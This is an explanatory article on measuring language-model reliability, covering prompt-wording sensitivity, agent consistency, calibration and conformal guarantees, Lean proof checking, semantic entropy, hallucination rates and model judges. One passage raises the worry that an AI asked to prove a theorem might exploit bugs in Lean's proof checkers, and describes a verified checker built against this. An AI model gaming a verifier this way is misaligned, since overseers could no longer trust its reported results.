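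Four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of one another on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the share of problems they solved reliably differed by up to 11.1 points. For 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, the typical model was right with some wordings and wrong with others.

The researchers also adapted pass@k and pass^k to use different wordings of a prompt instead of repeated attempts. On BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accessibility. But GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough.

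Such reversals occurred in 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility was within two points of each other. This rate is less surprising given the trade-off between the two measures, which makes a reversal likely when averages are equal, and certain when there are also only two wordings. Both gaps were larger than two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

A further experiment compared rewording a question with repeating it. When Qwen-3 8B answered a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time with identical wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Rewording caused more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A pass^k measured by repeating one wording therefore overstates how reliably the model answers users who phrase the request in their own way.

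Sometimes a change to the prompt lowers the average as well. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open-weight models on classifying single sentences. Moving the instruction away from the sentence lowered each model's accuracy by between 6 and 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% at sorting news stories by topic. The same change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks, so evaluators can't assume that a format harmless on one task will be harmless on another.

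### Consistency in agents

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) applies repeated testing to agents. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of GAIA and τ-bench. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and included GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The results don't cover the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models in Humanity's First Exam.

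One measure of outcome consistency is the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Using only five runs makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. A task with a true success probability of 0.5 should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

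Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Runs can still differ at that setting because of hardware rounding and server load. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to disturbances such as rephrased instructions, and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence.

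Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The formula may also explain part of this, since a weak model that always fails the hard tasks gets the maximum consistency score on them.

Inconsistent agents would be easier to use if they could identify the tasks they were likely to fail, but as the first section described, these models improved more in calibration than in discrimination. If an agent is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, its owner can predict roughly how many tasks will need correcting, but not which ones.

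A model's accuracy limits its pass^k to between $a^k$ and $a$, and this range is narrow when accuracy is close to 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra is accurate enough on Humanity's First Exam that its pass^4 over repeated runs of the same prompt couldn't have been below 91.5%. For an agent with 70% accuracy, pass^4 could be anywhere from 24% to 70%, and only repeated runs can show where it lies. Some people argue that consistency needs no measure of its own, because a sufficiently capable model will also be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks.

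The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page calls 90% success with unpredictable failures "unacceptable" for agents that work without supervision. This is clearly right for payments or permanent deletions, but it is too sweeping as a general rule, since by the threshold given earlier a 10% failure rate can be acceptable when mistakes are easy to undo.

### How many repeats are enough

The number of repeats needed depends on whether the evaluator wants a figure for one prompt or an average over many. If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the standard error of the success rate estimated from $n$ attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) used 30 runs of each configuration, based on a statistical power analysis. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models on data-science problems, repeated each prompt about 100 times.

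| Study | Attempts | Standard error if $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 5 | 0.13 |
| Kelly and colleagues | 6 | 0.12 |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 20 | 0.07 |
| *ReasonBENCH* | 30 | 0.05 |
| *One Run Is Not Enough* | About 100 | 0.03 |

Five or six attempts say little about one prompt. A model with a 0.9 chance of success gets six out of six 53% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence that it will always succeed. Pinning the probability down to within 0.05 either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 140 attempts. (How low a failure rate one can claim after seeing no failures at all is a separate calculation.)

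Estimating average accuracy takes far fewer repeats per prompt, because the errors on individual prompts largely cancel. An evaluator who wants only the average should spend the budget on new prompts. In Miller's true/false test, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the budget covers 3,000 answers, one answer to each of 3,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.9 points, while six answers to each of 500 prompts give 1.5 points.

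Measuring pass^k requires at least $k$ attempts per prompt, but even two are informative. In the October study, Faghih and colleagues tried two wordings of half the questions, which took the same number of attempts as one ordinary run. On every benchmark except the smallest, this method estimated average accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates accuracy. It also gave a first indication of how many questions each model answered correctly in both wordings.

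Repeating one prompt, however many times, can't show what a model will do on a different one. A model might answer an English prompt correctly 1,000 times out of 1,000 and then fail the first Welsh prompt it gets. Repeating a single request is the right test for a program that sends that same request every night. A chat service gets new requests all day, so its evaluator has to sample many prompts from actual use and repeat at least some of them.

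## How far an average can be narrowed to a single case

Suppose a model has answered 950 of 1,000 prompts correctly. A reasonable first estimate of the chance that its next answer will be right is 95%. If the next prompt contains a table, 79% seems a better estimate, because the model got 99% right on the 800 prompts without a table and only 79% on the 200 with one (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95). If the table is a scan, the estimate may need to change again, since the model's accuracy on scanned tables may differ from its accuracy on all tables.

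| Group | Prompts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| No table | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| Table | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| Typed table | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Scanned table | 50 | 17 | 34% |

The estimate has fallen from 95% to 34%, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed. The prompt is also about medicine, and the model got 76 of the 80 medical prompts with tables right, which brings the estimate back to 95%. The model got three of the four prompts with a scanned medical table right, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

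This is the *reference class problem*, in which one case belongs to many groups and each group gives it a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who described the problem in 1949, proposed using the narrowest group for which suitable statistics exist. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates the rule with a patient called Eric, whose chance of having a disease comes from the statistics for all patients with jaundice. The rule favours 34% over 79% here, because scanned tables are a narrower group than tables. It doesn't settle whether to use scanned tables or medical tables, since neither group contains the other, or whether four prompts are enough for suitable statistics.

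### Why one outcome can't measure a probability

More data would make the estimate of each group's success rate more precise, but it wouldn't show which group's rate is the true figure for this case. An *individual probability* is the probability of an outcome that happens only once, such as rain tomorrow or one patient's death within a year. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Weather records from the two worlds would look the same, so no amount of them could show whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 50%, 0% or 100%.

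A fuller description of each case doesn't help narrow an average to a single case. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that once the description makes every individual unique, no group of matching individuals is left to count.

Language models are a partial exception, because an evaluator can run the same prompt repeatedly to estimate the probability of a correct answer. But each individual answer is either right or wrong, so a probability assigned to it can only reflect what the person judging it knows.

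### When two forecasters disagree

One calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow while another gives 30%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that these forecasts don't contradict each other, because the two forecasters have grouped tomorrow with different sets of days. Tomorrow's weather alone can't show whether either figure is right. However, Roth and colleagues show that if two forecasters disagree often enough, data will show that at least one of them is wrong.

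Suppose one forecaster gives every answer to a table prompt a 90% chance of being right, and the other gives it 70%. Whatever the true rate is, at least one of them is off by 10 points or more. Reviewers check a fresh sample and find that 79% of the answers are right, so the first forecaster is 11 points too high and the second 9 points too low. Subtracting 11 points from the first forecaster's figures for table prompts makes them right on average. It also lowers that forecaster's Brier score by table prompts' share of all cases (0.2) times the square of the correction (0.11²), or about 0.0024. The second forecaster can then add 9 points.

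In general, let the two forecasts differ by more than $\epsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of cases. The procedure works as follows.

1. Split those cases into the ones where the first forecast is higher and the ones where the second is higher. At least one of these sets contains a share $\alpha/2$ or more of all cases.
2. Measure the actual success rate in each set. In the larger set, the average forecasts differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one of them is off by $\epsilon/2$ or more.
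3. Correct the worst average error, giving larger sets more weight, and repeat until the forecasts differ by more than $\epsilon$ on less than a share $\alpha$ of cases.

The process has to end, because every correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount and no Brier score can fall below zero.

The data requirement, which Roth and colleagues call remarkably small, doesn't grow with the complexity of the forecasters, but it is small only if they can tolerate a fair amount of remaining disagreement. Measuring the success rate of a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of cases takes roughly $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ cases, while the guarantee for the whole procedure takes roughly $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$. For $\alpha$ = 0.01 and $\epsilon$ = 0.05, that is 40,000 cases against 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The larger figure is a worst-case bound, and many disagreements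 would take far less data to resolve.

The procedure brings forecasters into agreement, but what they agree on may not be true. If neither looks at whether a table is a scan, they can both settle on 79% for every table and never discover the 34%. Some cases also remain in dispute. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can't tell him his true probability, but because few people are in his position, a decision-maker can send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours him.

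Nearly equal forecasts can still lead to opposite actions. If an operator releases only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, forecasts of 89% and 91% for the same answer lead to different decisions. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* describes an extension of the procedure that also makes the forecasters agree on the best action. The extension comes from *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024).

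### Marginal and conditional guarantees

A guarantee can hold on average or for each case. Let $X$ be what is known about a case in advance and $Y$ its outcome. A conformal method uses $n$ past cases to give the next one a set $C(X_{n+1})$ of possible outcomes, such as a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A *marginal guarantee* covers the average over all cases:

$$\Pr\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

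A *conditional guarantee* covers each value of $X$ separately:

$$\Pr\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha \quad\text{for almost every } x$$

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are 95% reliable on average but always wrong for patients under 25. This is possible if 4% of patients are under 25 and the doctor is right for 99% of the others, since 0.96 × 0.99 is just over 0.95.

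Conformal methods provide the marginal guarantee for any distribution of cases, as long as the past and new cases are exchangeable. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide the conditional guarantee on the same terms. If a method satisfies it for every possible distribution, then for any distribution the expected length of its range is infinite:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{length}(C(x))\big]=\infty$$

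This holds at almost every $x$ that has zero probability of occurring exactly, as any precise value of a continuous measurement does.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. They take one such value, $x_0$, and imagine a second world that differs from the real one only at $x_0$, where the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range a million units long. The past cases almost certainly don't include $x_0$, so they look the same in both worlds, and the method has to treat $x_0$ the same way in both. In the second world, a 90% guarantee requires a set that averages at least 900,000 units long, so the method must give an equally long set in the real world. The range could have been any length, so the expected length of the set has no limit.

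A version of the proof also covers outcomes that are either right or wrong. In the second world, the answer to $x_0$ is right with probability one half. A method with a 90% guarantee must then include at least 1.8 of the two possible verdicts on average, so it must list both "right" and "wrong" at least 80% of the time.

Prompts are text, so each has some chance of recurring, but this hardly weakens the argument. If a prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any given case, the chance that it appears among 10,000 past cases is about 1 in 100,000. A prompt that a program sends every night is different, because its own past results can support a guarantee.

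Assumptions about the distribution can also change the result. Tibshirani and colleagues contrast their theorem with ordinary linear regression, which assumes the outcome is a straight-line function of $X$ plus bell-shaped noise of constant spread. The textbook prediction interval is then valid at every $x$, because these assumptions rule out a distribution that behaves differently at a single point.

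### Every group above a certain size

A natural compromise is to give up on single cases and ask for a guarantee in every group that contains at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A marginal guarantee achieves this if it is strict enough. Suppose the overall error rate is at most $\alpha\delta$. For any group $G$ with a share of at least $\delta$,

$$\alpha\delta\ \ge\ \Pr\{\text{error}\}\ \ge\ \Pr\{\text{error and } X\in G\}\ \ge\ \delta\,\Pr\{\text{error}\mid X\in G\}$$

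so the error rate within the group is at most $\alpha$. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the overall error rate has to be at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. An operator who would have accepted 100 errors in 1,000 cases is allowed only one.

Barber and colleagues proved that when every case is distinct, no method can do essentially better than this in the average length of its ranges. With bell-shaped outcomes, ranges with 99.9% coverage are twice as long as ranges with 90% coverage. A standard conformal method also needs at least 999 labelled cases, instead of nine, to give a finite range.

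The reason is that "every group" includes groups nobody would think to name. If every case is distinct, a list of the cases with the most extreme outcomes is a group, and the guarantee has to hold for it too. In the example at the start of this section, the 50 prompts that the model got wrong are such a group. They make up 5% of the total, and the model's accuracy on them is 0%.

### Guarantees that are possible

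The simplest solution is to define the groups before looking at the outcomes. If the groups don't overlap, a conformal method can set a separate threshold for each. Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups. It calculates a range for each group a case belongs to and uses the widest. A scanned medical table would get the wider of the ranges for scanned tables and medical tables, so nobody has to choose between the two groups.

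The number and variety of groups still matter. Barber and colleagues measure this with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If it is small compared with the number of labelled cases, $n$, the ranges can be close to the best available for that set of groups. If it is at least $2n+2$ and the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data, the ranges can again be no shorter than those from the strict marginal guarantee. For example, the groups of images within some distance of a point in the 2,048-feature space used for FID have a VC dimension of 2,049. With 1,000 labelled images the threshold is 2,002, so even a guarantee for "images similar to this one" would need ranges at least as long as those from the strict marginal guarantee.

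*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to forecasts by requiring them to be calibrated within each group on a chosen list, as well as overall. A constant forecast of 95% is calibrated for the 1,000 prompts above, but it fails if the list includes prompts with tables. A forecast of 99% without a table and 79% with one passes that test but fails if the list also includes scanned tables. A developer can fix each failure with the kind of correction Roth and colleagues use. They caution that multicalibrated forecasts are not unique, so two forecasters can pass every test on the list and still disagree about many individuals.

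Dwork and colleagues connect multicalibration to a kind of audit. A medical board receives patients' files, each with a survival forecast and an outcome. The outcomes are either what happened or random draws using the forecast probabilities. If no test available to the board can tell the real outcomes from the random draws, the board has no evidence against the forecasts. Multicalibration on a suitable list of groups ensures that a corresponding collection of tests can't distinguish the two kinds of outcomes. The forecasts may still differ from the true individual probabilities, if those exist, in ways the tests can't detect.

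Another approach is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcome distributions. Past cases near $x$ then provide evidence about $x$ itself. According to *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the error in conditional coverage then shrinks at a rate of

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{s/(2s+d)}$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness and $d$ is the number of features. With $s=1$ and one feature, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. With ten features it takes about 4,000 times as much. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for language models, since a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

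Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit how unevenly errors can be spread. Suppose a method misses the true outcome in 0% of cases in one neighbourhood of similar cases and in 20% of cases in another of equal size. The average is 10%, which satisfies a marginal guarantee of 90%. Lee and Ren instead limit the root mean square of the local miss rates, which is 14% here, so this method would fail. More generally, they limit the $k$th root of the average $k$th power. For a neighbourhood drawn at random,

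$$\Pr\{\text{local miss rate}\ge\epsilon\}\ \le\ (\alpha/\epsilon)^k$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the chance of drawing a neighbourhood with a miss rate of 20% or more is at most 50% for $k=1$, 25% for $k=2$ and 12.5% for $k=3$.

The guarantee for $k=2$ is possible because Lee and Ren assign two past cases to each randomly drawn neighbourhood. The chance that two independent cases from a neighbourhood both miss is the square of its miss rate, so the pairs provide evidence about the squared miss rates. The method uses neighbourhoods because a single value of $X$ usually comes with only one outcome. Lee and Ren note that repeated outcomes for the same $X$ make a guarantee about individual values possible, and for language models these could come from running a prompt several times. Even then, the guarantee would limit how many prompts have high error rates but would not identify which ones.

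A developer can also measure how close a method comes to conditional coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides an open-source package for this, covmetrics. A good result is evidence about the data tested but doesn't guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution.

### Does a group's rate apply to its members?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) disputes a claim often made in writing on algorithmic fairness, that if risk scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" for people of every race. Hu argues that each person also belongs to many other groups, in which the same score may be badly calibrated. Adding "on average" to the claim doesn't solve the problem, because it still assumes that racial groups are the right ones to average over. A developer also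 can't calibrate the scores within every group unless the predictor is perfect, because the people a system gets wrong are themselves a group.

The objection also applies to outputs. A 79% forecast could be calibrated for table prompts in English and for table prompts in French, and still be far too high for a scanned table in either language.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". On this account, a probability is the output of a prediction method, which turns selected information into a number, and is never a property of the event. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so a decision-maker should choose one that is calibrated on the sets that matter for the decision.

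Höltgen supports this with a simple result. Let $y_i$ be 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, let $p_i$ be the forecast, and let $u_i(1)$ and $u_i(0)$ be the value of each outcome. If the forecasts add up to the number of events that happen within every set of cases with the same stakes, then

$$\sum_i \big[y_i u_i(1)+(1-y_i)u_i(0)\big]=\sum_i \big[p_i u_i(1)+(1-p_i)u_i(0)\big]$$

The left side is the total value the decision-maker receives, and the right side is the total the forecasts predict. The forecasts don't have to match anyone's individual probability.

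Suppose each right answer that an operator releases saves one minute and each wrong one wastes nine. By the rule given earlier, the operator should release an answer if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. The operator could apply this rule to the 1,000 answers above with three different calibrated forecasts.

| Forecast based on | Released | Wrong among released | Minutes saved, predicted and actual |
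|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Whether there is a table | 800 | 8 | 720 |
| Whether there is a table, and whether it is a scan | 950 | 17 | 780 |

All three forecasts match their totals exactly, but the more detailed ones save more time. The operator therefore has good reason to use the best group available, even without knowing whether a better one exists.

This is a convincing defence of the operator's policy, because the operator makes many decisions with the same stakes. It doesn't fully answer Hu, who is concerned with what a score means for one person. Höltgen accepts that the defence is weaker for a few grave decisions, such as the choice of treatment for breast cancer, because we can't safely assume that forecasts will be calibrated over so few cases. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to expect a small error in the next forecast.

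The two views differ less over what an operator can truthfully tell a user. The operator can say that the model was right on 17 of 50 prompts with scanned tables, which is true whatever other groups the user's prompt belongs to. The claim that this answer has a 34% chance of being right depends on the operator's choice to group the prompt with other scans, and four medical prompts are too few to show whether that was the best choice.

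## Judging one answer

An operator who can check an answer directly may not need to know how often the model succeeds on any group of problems. Suppose a model says that 8,051 equals 83 × 97. Finding those factors takes some effort, but anyone can multiply them in a minute. They then know that this answer is correct, whether the model solves 95% of such problems or 5%.

Few answers are that easy to check. For the rest, an evaluator can look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer, or ask a second model to grade it. Both methods give weaker evidence than a direct check, and the first model's average score still matters when an evaluator uses either one.

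### Tests, calculations and proofs

How far a check can replace the average depends on how many wrong answers it misses. Let $b$ be the share of answers that are right before the check, and suppose the check accepts every right answer and a share $m$ of the wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)\,m}$$

A complete check has $m=0$, so every answer it accepts is right, even from a model that almost never succeeds. If the check misses 1% of wrong answers, the model's average accuracy matters again. When the model is right 95% of the time, 99.9% of accepted answers are right, but when it is right 1% of the time, only about 50% are.

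Software tests are usually incomplete. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but gives the wrong answer for 2100. Passing tests also doesn't mean that anyone would want the code. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that grades an agent's change to a program on whether the program's maintainer would accept it.

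Mathematical proofs can be checked completely. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. An AI had written the proof, as Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read it all, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria that the proof met:

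1. *The statement is the right one.* Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before. It says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. In the log kept by Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, all 175,187 modules compiled without an error.
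3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is the one in Mathlib.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two older versions of the checkers returned "declined" because they couldn't process one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded these results as abstentions rather than rejections. A newer version of one of the checkers accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

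None of these criteria refers to how often the AI's proofs are right. If the AI had written 999,999 faulty proofs before this one, the evidence that this one is correct would be just as strong. The earlier failures would matter only to someone deciding whether to pay for another attempt.

### What a proof check leaves out

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof checker Lean, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks correct and compiles, but no proof of it would compile.

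Accidentally making a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the checker can then accept a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended claim.

A related gap appeared when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

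Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because its statement takes one line and uses only definitions already in Mathlib.

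Compiling is weak evidence without the other criteria. In a discussion in Lean's *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had announced a formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis conceded that it was more of a sketch. The replacement compiled cleanly, but its author described the main result as a "biconditional lemma". A biconditional shows only that two statements are true or false together, so it doesn't prove either one.

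The checker can also be faulty. Breitner reports a short spike in 2026 of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. The kernel is the small program that makes the final check of each proof. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this without being asked to, but built con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

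Most answers have no formal statement to check against. The pharmacist with the AI-written leaflet can redo its arithmetic and look up the maximum dose, but no program can confirm that the warnings are complete and that a worried patient will understand them.

### Signs of uncertainty in the model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so the simplest signal is the probability of the answer it produced. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ to a prompt $x$, this is

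$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Long answers get low probabilities even when every token is likely. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.36. Evaluators can correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which here is 0.95. The probability also depends on the wording, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one fact may still split it among five ways of phrasing that fact.

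Asking the model to state its confidence avoids the problem of wording and works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. But the stated number is also generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right.

A third signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. It is more likely to be right if the answers agree. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but comparing free text requires recognising when two sentences mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this in four steps.

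1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, with the model's randomness switched on.
2. Take the answers one at a time. If an answer and a member of an existing group each imply the other, given the question, put the answer in that group. Otherwise start a new group. Another language model usually decides which answers imply which.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $C$ and rescale so that the totals, $p(C)$, sum to 1. If the probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the answers.
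4. Calculate

$$-\sum_C p(C)\,\ln p(C)$$

Suppose someone asks a model five times for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The answers are "4 g", "4,000 mg", "four grams", "eight 500 mg tablets" and "3 g". As strings of text, all five differ, and their entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible with five answers. By meaning there are only two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

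$$-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\approx 0.50$$

If all five had meant 4 g, it would have been 0.

Semantic entropy is a score for the prompt, so all answers to that prompt get the same value. "4 g" and "3 g" both get 0.50, although 80% of the answers are in the first one's group and 20% are in the second's. Anyone judging a single answer should also look at the share of answers in its group.

### Testing a confidence signal

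Evaluators test these signals on answers whose correctness they already know. AUROC covers all cut-offs, but an operator will use only one, so it also helps to measure the error rate on the questions the system still answers after abstaining on a fixed share.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the operator withholds the 200 answers with the highest semantic entropy. If 120 of the withheld answers are wrong, the remaining 800 include 80 errors, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. A signal no better than chance would have left the rate at about 20%, and a perfect one would have reduced it to zero.

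In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. An AUROC of 0.79 means that when one right and one wrong answer are compared, semantic entropy rates the wrong one as more reliable about a fifth of the time. The models tested date from 2023. Rabanser and colleagues found that the stated confidence of newer agents has improved more in calibration than in discrimination.

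Every signal based on agreement misses errors that the model repeats. If a model has learned a wrong dose, it may give that dose five times out of five, which yields a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limited their claim to errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

This limitation may matter more as models improve. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on Humanity's First Exam were on prompts it failed repeatedly. Agreement could flag these failures only if the wrong answers to a prompt differed from one another. Agreement is much more useful for a model like Scatter.

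### How often models guess

A model can also act on its own uncertainty by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, separates wrong answers from declined questions. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The rate is a population-level metric of decisions the model makes on individual questions.

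The rates varied widely across models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the questions it got right aren't in the denominator. The table converts the October figures into results per 100 questions. (Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.)

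| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Of the three models, Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. If a right answer saves a minute and a wrong one wastes nine, as in the earlier example, then over 100 questions Argon saves about 29 minutes and Carbon about 16, while Opus 5.5 loses about 91. If a wrong answer wastes only half a minute, Opus 5.5 saves the most time.

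Accuracy alone would not show this difference. When the test launched in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported an accuracy of 39% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5, but a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Per 100 questions, Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2026, because Artificial Analysis has since removed, revised and added questions.

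The hallucination rate is a weak measure on its own, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models that know little but rarely guess could still be useful by passing the questions they can't answer to an external tool.

### How a poor grader can rank models well

A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's outputs. Developers use model judges because the judges are much cheaper than human graders and can grade text that no program can check. A judge can be quite unreliable on single answers and still show which of two models is better.

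Suppose Model A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and Model B on the other 45%. A judge compares each pair of answers and picks the better one 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. Model A then wins when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

$$0.55\times 0.7+0.45\times 0.3=0.52$$

In general, if the true win rate is $w$ and the judge's accuracy is $a$, the observed win rate differs from one half by $(2a-1)(w-\tfrac12)$. The judge's mistakes shrink Model A's lead from 5 points to 2, but they don't reverse it. With independent pairs, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which gives these results:

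| Pairs judged | Chance that Model A comes out ahead | Single verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 30% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 30% |

Judging more pairs makes the ranking nearly certain, but it doesn't make each verdict more reliable. When the judge prefers Model A's answer, that answer is better 74% of the time (0.385/0.52), compared with 66% when it prefers Model B's.

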